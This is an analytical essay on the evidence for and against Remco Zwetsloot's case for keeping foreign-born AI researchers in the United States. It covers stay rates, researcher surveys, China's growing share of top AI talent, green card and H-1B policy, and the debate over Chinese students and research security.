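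The realised stay rates also have weaknesses. Corrigan and colleagues wanted to use the 2019 survey, but the foundation warned that graduates living abroad were less likely to respond, which could bias the results. They used the 2017 data instead, though both surveys gave an overall rate of about 77%. The 2017 data came too early to show the full effect of the Indian green-card backlog, because everyone in the backlog the brief describes applied in 2010 or later. Finally, graduates who stay in the United States may also work for institutions elsewhere. Axios (2022) pointed out that China had adapted its research programmes so that scientists based abroad could also hold positions in China.

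### What researchers said about moving

Zwetsloot and his colleagues also asked people why they stay or leave, because records cannot show this. In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed people with AI PhDs from 20 top-ranked US programmes. They emailed 2,325 graduates between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 (11%) completed the survey. Of these, 211 worked in the United States and 43 abroad.

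Of the 69 non-citizens working in the United States who reported their visa status, 60% had significant difficulties with the immigration system. Those who did mentioned high costs, long waits and hostile staff, and 44% of them had visa problems involving a spouse or relative. Only three of the 24 non-citizens working in other countries (12%) reported such difficulties. More than three-quarters of those who had trouble in the United States said it made them more likely to leave. But all of them were still there when they answered, so the survey is better evidence that researchers are frustrated than that they leave.

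In their own words, half of the 43 people abroad gave family reasons for leaving, 35% mentioned research opportunities elsewhere and 23%, or ten people, mentioned immigration. When they rated a list of factors, a third called the US immigration system extremely relevant and 59% at least somewhat relevant. The survey's totals imply that about a dozen of the 43 were US citizens, who need no visa themselves, so immigration problems were probably more common among the foreigners who left than these percentages suggest. With so few people, though, each answer shifts a percentage by more than two points.

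The survey also largely missed people who had returned to China. The team could not find email addresses for everyone, and 17% of those without an address worked in China, compared with 1% of those it could contact. Only 21 respondents were born in China, and 71% of them saw some likelihood of returning at some point in their careers. This is compatible with the 91% five-year stay rate, because someone can be open to returning one day and still stay for decades.

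For *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed a wider group. They contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, regardless of where they had trained. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) responded. Of these, 209 lived in the United States and only 21 in China.

Survey respondents named the countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% named it, well ahead of Britain (35%), Canada (28%) and Switzerland (25%). Because 58% is the share who put their chance above 25%, the share expected to move there could be anywhere from about 15% to 69%, even if everyone judges their own chances perfectly. Suppose 100 researchers answer and 58 name the United States. If those 58 each have a chance just above 25% and the other 42 have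 none, the expected number of moves is about 58 × 0.25 = 14.5. If all 58 are certain to move and the other 42 each have a 25% chance, it is 58 + 42 × 0.25 = 68.5.

The United States appealed to researchers from everywhere, while China appealed mainly to those who had earned their first degree there, 53% of whom might move to China.

When asked what matters in such a decision, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 47% the ease of immigration. They could select any number of factors, so these percentages show how many people considered each factor, not how much weight they gave it. Among researchers living in the United States, 69% thought visa problems seriously hampered AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada. Many of these respondents were citizens judging conditions in their field, so the 69%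 does not measure how many had visa trouble themselves.

Both questionnaires suggest that good jobs draw researchers to the United States and that visas are an obstacle. They do not show how many more would stay if visa rules changed. Aiken and colleagues expected reform to keep some people but make no difference to others, who leave because of a parent or a particular laboratory. Estimating the size of the effect would require comparing similar graduates under different rules.

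Another gap is that no federal survey followed the careers of master's graduates. According to Zwetsloot's article, they made up 79% of international AI graduates, while PhDs made up only 5%. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, later estimated that about half of international master's graduates across all subjects stayed long term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. If AI graduates stayed at similar rates, fewer than half would stay overall, even with a very high PhD stay rate. AI graduates may stay at higher rates because employers want them, but Zwetsloot's figures cannot show whether they do.

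### Retention since 2019

Since these studies, the United States and China have had a pandemic, visa disputes and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which failed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, checked whether researchers had left as a result. In their sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

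This is strong evidence against a mass departure of established researchers, but weaker evidence about new graduates, who have no professorship or long record at an American company to keep them. Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, followed careers for longer. They matched STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later papers, and used the institutions named on those papers to infer who had moved abroad. About 10% of graduates left within five years and 25% within fifteen, and these rates had been stable for decades. Among graduates with AI-related dissertations, between 20% and 30% left within fifteen years.

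These percentages include Americans, who make up more than half of the graduates and seldom leave. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about a quarter of foreign graduates left within five years and about half within fifteen. The five-year figure is fairly close to Corrigan and colleagues' finding that 19% of the classes of 2012–2015 had left. The fifteen-year figure is much higher than the 27% they found for the classes of 2000–2003 after about the same time. Shvadron and colleagues describe their rates as consistent with the earlier surveys, but the long-term figures are hard to reconcile.

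Americans who emigrated explain some of the gap, but the choice of people to follow probably explains more. Shvadron and colleagues include only graduates with at least five papers, so they count a professor in Seoul but miss someone who joins an American company and never publishes. The federal survey may overstate how many stay, because it samples fewer graduates abroad and they respond less often. The true long-term stay rate for foreign PhDs may therefore be below 73%, but it is probably above half.

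About half of recent leavers went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China. About a fifth of all leavers therefore went to China, which is close to CSET's figure for AI.

Shvadron and colleagues also found that the United States keeps much of the benefit when a scientist leaves, so a departure is a smaller loss than a stay rate might suggest. American patent owners account for about 70% of patent citations to papers that emigrants wrote before leaving, and about 50% of citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The destination country's share rises only from 2% to 10%.

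Newer federal data also show no collapse in the share who stay. Jauregui-Volpe, in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering Talent*, reports that 32,650 of 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned doctorates between 2017 and 2019, or 73%, lived in the United States in 2023. This is slightly below the earlier 77%, though the two figures may cover different ranges of subjects. Neither this figure nor Shvadron and colleagues' study covers anyone who graduated after 2019.

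The clearest change is in how many leading AI researchers never come to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) examined where these researchers study and work. Its main result, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, is that the share working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6% between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The 2025 sample consists of 10,280 NeurIPS authors, nearly 60% of whom took their first degree in China, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Of those with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57% in 2022.

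China now educates a larger share of the authors, and a larger share of those it educates work there. If the share of Chinese-educated authors working in China had remained at 57%, the growth in their number alone would have raised China's share of all authors to about 34%, so each change accounts for roughly half of the rise. Conference papers are an imperfect measure because they leave out researchers whose employers keep their work secret. If American companies are more secretive than Chinese ones, the figures understate the American share.

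A high stay rate is compatible with all of this, since it counts only people who came to the United States. China gains few researchers from America. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had moved the other way.

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, looked at 356 authors of papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had returned. This is compatible with the 87 out of 100 who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, which was drawn from people at American institutions. Hoover started with authors at a Chinese company, where researchers who settled in America would rarely appear.

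## His case on immigration, Chinese students and competition with China

Zwetsloot argues that people with advanced AI skills are scarce, that many of those in the United States were born abroad, and that most of the foreigners the country trains stay. But he says it may lose this advantage because its visa system is getting worse while other countries make better offers. He concludes that Congress should let more foreigners with these skills stay.

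In *America's human capital edge* (2023), a Brookings podcast interview, Zwetsloot recalled that the Soviet Union had about as many people as the United States, so Washington could compete by training Americans. China has four times as many people as the United States, and he considers immigration perhaps the only lasting advantage America has over it.

### How well the premises hold

In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) relied mostly on job adverts and salaries as evidence that AI talent was scarce. Demand for deep-learning skills on one large jobs site grew more than thirtyfold between 2015 and 2017. They also warned that nobody knew how large the shortage was. One company counted 22,000 people with PhDs who could do AI research, and another counted over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning.

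The shortage turned out to vary by occupation. Two of Zwetsloot's colleagues, Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky, found little evidence of a general AI talent gap, according to CSET. An article in The Hill about CSET's analysis said that demand probably exceeded supply for computer research scientists, but that universities had responded to the demand for software developers and data scientists. So the first premise is sound for researchers, and the nine-figure pay packages that Lawfare describes suggest that the best of them are still scarce. The shortage is a weaker reason to lift limits for everyone with an advanced STEM degree, as Zwetsloot's broadest proposal would.

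The second premise is easier to support. Among computer scientists working in the United States, 59% of those with PhDs and 51% of those with master's degrees were born abroad. The career records and federal surveys support the third premise well for PhDs, but it is not well supported for master's graduates.

The fourth premise is mostly about green cards. In *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, a 2021 paper for CSIS, Zwetsloot cited an estimate that an Indian with a STEM PhD and a new job offer would wait 84 years for a green card. Canada advertised in American technology hubs with the slogan "H-1B Problems? Pivot to Canada", and more than 20,000 workers moved there from American companies and universities between 2017 and 2019.

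People in the 84-year queue can keep extending their H-1B visas, as Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) explain in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, which Zwetsloot co-wrote. The long queue is therefore compatible with a high stay rate. Those waiting remain in the country, but changing jobs is risky and their future is uncertain. Retention figures don't measure this harm, and they make it harder to show that it drives people out. To show that, the CSIS paper relies on CSET's small survey of AI PhDs who had left. The paper describes them all as international, although some were probably Americans.

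### What he proposed

Zwetsloot mainly objects to the caps on green cards. The government can issue about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and more than half of those in the main categories go to spouses and children. A separate limit of 7% per country makes the wait especially long for Indians. Arnold and colleagues proposed ending the country limit and exempting graduates of top US AI programmes from the caps. By 2021 Zwetsloot wanted to exempt advanced STEM graduates in general.

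The size of that change depends on who counts as advanced. By his figures, US universities produce around 20,000 international STEM PhDs and 100,000 master's graduates a year. Exempting only PhDs would be a modest reform. If master's graduates were included and most found sponsors, the exemption could admit more workers each year than the whole employment-based system does now.

Under Zwetsloot's proposal, graduates would still need an employer to sponsor them for a green card. He thought this would protect American workers and discourage sham universities that sell degrees to people who want visas. If Congress refused a general exemption, he suggested a special category for security-related technology, modeled on a bipartisan House bill with at most 500 places a year.

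OPT, which matters earlier in a graduate's career, rests on regulation, so an administration could abolish it without Congress. The first Trump administration reportedly came close to doing so. *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, the 2019 study by Zwetsloot's team at CSET, therefore suggested writing both OPT and a route from study to work into statute. Intel had said that without OPT it could hire only 30% of the highly skilled graduates it was hiring.

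The same study suggested a visa for entrepreneurs, because most work visas require an employer to sponsor the applicant. Arnold and colleagues cite research from Cornell and the University of California, San Diego, which found that foreign PhDs who need a visa are as likely as Americans to apply to startups and to receive offers from them, but 56% less likely to work at one. This is better evidence than CSET's career records for the claim that visas, and not just a preference for large employers, keep foreign graduates out of small companies.

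The White House wanted to give skilled workers a larger share of the existing visas instead. Zwetsloot told Axios in 2019 that raising the caps would do much more to keep the best people. Arnold and colleagues accepted that some reallocation could help, especially a preference for higher-paid applicants, since AI employers tend to pay more.

### The forecast of Chinese doctorates

Zwetsloot's main evidence that the United States cannot rely on training Americans is a forecast in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021). The paper projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM PhDs in 2025 and American universities 39,959. Excluding international students, the American figure was 23,256, less than a third of China's.

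For China, they started from the education ministry's count of new PhD students. In recent years, about 93 students had graduated for every 100 who had started six years earlier, so they projected about 77,000 graduates in 2025 from the 83,134 students who started in 2019. The US government publishes no equivalent count, so for the United States they started from the 33,759 PhDs awarded in 2019 and applied a growth rate of 2.85% a year, the average growth in new enrolments in a survey of graduate schools. They assumed that international students would continue to earn 42% of American STEM PhDs.

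The figure of 93 is not a true completion rate, because most Chinese students finish in three to five years and many of the 2025 graduates started after 2019. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought this might make their estimate somewhat low, but it could also be too high if rapid expansion caused more students to drop out.

The choice of fields affects the result more than either of these problems. The brief gives projections for 2025 under three definitions:

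| Fields counted | United States | China | Chinese PhDs per US PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, including health sciences | 39,959 | 77,179 | 1.9 |
| STEM, excluding health sciences | 35,622 | 59,053 | 1.7 |
| Science and engineering, including social science | 49,538 | 61,326 | 1.2 |

China leads in every row, but the claim that it would nearly double American output depends on counting medicine and leaving out social science.

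On quality, the brief reports that about 45% of Chinese PhDs come from 42 elite universities, and that universities run by central ministries accounted for most of the recent growth in enrolment. Zwetsloot adds in the CSIS paper that Chinese universities ranked in the global top 500 produced about 26,500 STEM PhDs in 2019, against 22,000 from similarly ranked American ones. Evidence from the job market is less favourable, as some studies suggest most Chinese PhDs end up in jobs with little or no research, though fewer than half of American PhDs do research either.

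Growth rates up to 2022 suggest that the gap between China and America in STEM PhDs widened faster than Zwetsloot and colleagues expected. Their numbers imply rises of 83% for China and 58% for America between 2007 and 2022. According to Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S*, a chart based on official figures, China's output more than doubled over those years, to over 50,000, while America's rose 41%. The chart seems to count fewer fields, so its totals are not comparable with theirs. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also reports in *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) that Chinese PhD output is still growing faster than America's.

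The forecast supports immigration reform less directly than it seems to. The 40,000 American PhDs already include about 16,700 international students, so even if all of them stayed, China would still produce nearly twice as many. To match China's total, the United States would also have to recruit very large numbers of people who trained elsewhere. The stronger argument for reform is that the United States can attract the best researchers from many countries, though a count of doctorates cannot show whether that is true.

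### Chinese students and research security

Many of the graduates Zwetsloot wants to keep in the United States are Chinese. He accepts that China tries to acquire American technology for its companies and army, and that some students may help, wittingly or not. But in an April 2021 essay for Foreign Affairs, "Chinese Students Are Not a Fifth Column", he and Zachary Arnold argued against banning Chinese STEM students. According to CSET, their main point was that turning away foreign talent hampers American innovation. They also quoted the head of the Communist Party's talent coordination group as complaining that China loses more top talent than any other country. A ban would send home some of the people Beijing has failed to attract.

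The United States already had a partial ban under Proclamation 10043, which the Trump administration issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the army. The proclamation left key terms undefined. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) considered several ways officials might apply it and estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. According to CSET, that is about a fifth of the Chinese students who start US graduate programmes in STEM each year.

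The recorded numbers are lower than the estimate. CNN's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students could be hurting* reports that the State Department had counted at least 1,000 people in 2020. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, says the policy stopped nearly 3,000. These figures probably leave out students whom the policy discouraged from applying, so they do not show whether the estimate was too high.

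In his 2021 paper, Zwetsloot asked officials to apply the proclamation narrowly, with clear guidance on how to judge the risk each person posed. He did not ask for its repeal. He also proposed a national centre to analyse public information about foreign science, since by one estimate China had about 100,000 analysts doing such work and the US government perhaps 100. CSET's 2019 study suggested requiring disclosure of foreign recruitment activities, similar to the law on foreign agents. Zwetsloot also wanted Washington to act with its allies, because China could otherwise get the same technology from laboratories in Britain or Japan.

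These measures have limits. Emily Weinstein of CSET found that China's talent programmes became more secretive under American scrutiny. This secrecy makes public sources less useful and honest disclosure less likely. Judging individuals is also difficult. In a paper Zwetsloot co-wrote, Arnold and colleagues quote an intelligence veteran who thought screening would "almost certainly fail" to predict what students will do, partly because the technology they might steal may not exist yet. The paper's objection to broad vetting also weakens Zwetsloot's later proposal to assess each applicant's risk.

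### Objections to his case

Opponents can accept Zwetsloot's retention figures and still reject his conclusion, because a stay rate doesn't measure what information people pass on. The Japan Times (2020) warned that China expects its scientists to serve state interests whether they work at home or abroad. Someone who stays for decades may also learn more worth passing on than someone who leaves at once. A September 2025 report by the House committee on competition with China, cited in Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026), accused the Pentagon's research office of failing to protect taxpayer-funded research.

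Averages are also of little use if a few people matter most. The intelligence veteran doubted that even 1% of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in the United States were involved in theft. But 1% would be 3,600 people, and the estimate relied on cases that had reached courts and regulators. Scientists who return to China openly can also matter, such as the US-trained researchers at DeepSeek. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that about a quarter of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers had spent time in the United States.

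The most famous returnee is Qian Xuesen, a Caltech scientist who went back to China in 1955 and helped build its nuclear and missile programmes. According to CFR, the US had first revoked his security clearance and refused him citizenship. His case shows how much one person can contribute to a rival, but also that suspicion can drive scientists to take their knowledge there.

Zwetsloot replies that broad visa bans are the wrong tool. He and his co-authors prefer investment screening, better information security and prosecution, which target the transfer itself. They add that if bans leave companies short of workers, the companies will move research abroad, where it may be harder to protect. This argument is persuasive against excluding a whole nationality, but less so for a laboratory doing sensitive defence work, where one leak could do more harm than losing several good researchers.

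Another objection is that foreign hiring lowers pay or opportunity for Americans. In 2019 Zwetsloot and his co-authors said without qualification that foreign AI talent was not crowding out Americans. They cited executives who said they would hire both a qualified American and a qualified foreigner, though executives have an interest in saying so. By 2021 he was more careful. He called fears of displacement exaggerated, cited economic research that generally found neutral or positive effects on jobs and wages, and noted that when fewer foreigners applied to physics PhD programmes, universities shrank the programmes instead of admitting more Americans. He also conceded that even a little displacement was a cause for concern.

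His evidence on job creation is weaker. In the Brookings interview he said that each international entrepreneur who starts a company creates around a thousand jobs on average, but the source he used in 2021 found an average of more than 1,200 jobs at companies worth at least $1 billion. Most startups never reach that value, and the figure does not subtract jobs lost at other companies.

His own data show that most AI graduates who leave the United States go to allied countries, which is a further problem for his case. When his hosts at Brookings suggested that a move to Canada was no great loss, he partly agreed, but replied that companies also open offices where their workers can get visas. The 2019 workforce paper had likewise warned that American companies were moving AI research abroad. A later CSET study he wrote with Roxanne Heston found that these companies had laboratories around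 the world, but that most of their AI staff were still in the United States.

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that reform is not urgent if people stay despite the obstacles. CSET's 2019 report answered that even a brief rise in other countries' appeal could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences", as Axios quoted it. The effects could last because researchers go where good work is happening and bring more of it with them. Once a cluster has formed in Toronto or Beijing, shortening the American green card queue may not move it back.

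Events since 2019 support the mechanism more than the remedy. China's share of top researchers has risen sharply even though US retention has held up. Better visa rules might attract some people who now never come to the US. But much of China's gain comes from training and employing its own researchers, which US immigration law does little to prevent.

### What became of the proposals

Congress came closest to lifting the green card caps in 2022, when the House version of the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to subsidise semiconductor manufacturing, included many more green cards for STEM graduates. Senator Chuck Grassley told journalists that he agreed with the measure but did not want a national security bill to set a precedent on immigration, which belonged to the Judiciary Committee. The final act omitted the provision. The final defence bill for 2021 had already left out the 500-place scheme.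 In *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (April 2025), ITIF was still asking for a special H-1B category or a green card route for AI researchers.

Administrations could do more on their own. In 2021 the Biden administration revived a rule that lets some foreign entrepreneurs stay in the country, and in January 2022 it clarified how STEM graduates could qualify for visas for extraordinary ability and for waivers that shorten the green card application. Zwetsloot had recommended all of these steps, but he also said that such measures would have limited effect without higher caps. In the main legal challenge to OPT, an appeals court upheld the program in 2022 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. OPT remained a regulation, so an administration could still narrow it without Congress.

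In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers, for an initial twelve months, to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad. Immigration officials said in October that the charge did not apply to people who changed their status inside the country, so many graduates moving from OPT to an H-1B were exempt. Zwetsloot had also wanted higher H-1B fees, to pay for training Americans. By his figures, adjusting the fees for inflation would have raised them by about 30%, and he cited another proposal that would have nearly tripled the money for training. A $100,000 charge is hardest on the startups he wanted to help.

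A rule issued in December 2025 gave H-1B applicants at higher wage levels better odds in the lottery. Arnold and colleagues had expected a similar preference to help AI employers. The Economic Innovation Group calculated that ranking applicants by wage alone in 2024 would have raised AI workers' share of new H-1B visas from 1.1% to 3.9%. The actual rule compares wages within an occupation and region, so its effect may be smaller, and it puts new graduates on entry-level pay at a disadvantage.

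Policy on Chinese students moved furthest from Zwetsloot's advice. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas, including those of students in "critical" fields, which it did not specify. More than 100,000 students could be affected if officials counted all 18 technologies on a government list as critical, according to the Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work*. The US-China Education Trust notes that Chinese enrolment had already fallen since 2019, to 277,000 in 2024.

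Trump himself soon spoke differently about Chinese students. The Patriot Post's *Spying and Espionage Belie Trump's Policy on Chinese Students*, a conservative critique from September 2025, quotes him saying that he was honoured to have them and that "we check, and we're careful". That sounds close to Zwetsloot's position, but Trump's stated reason was that struggling American colleges would suffer without Chinese students.
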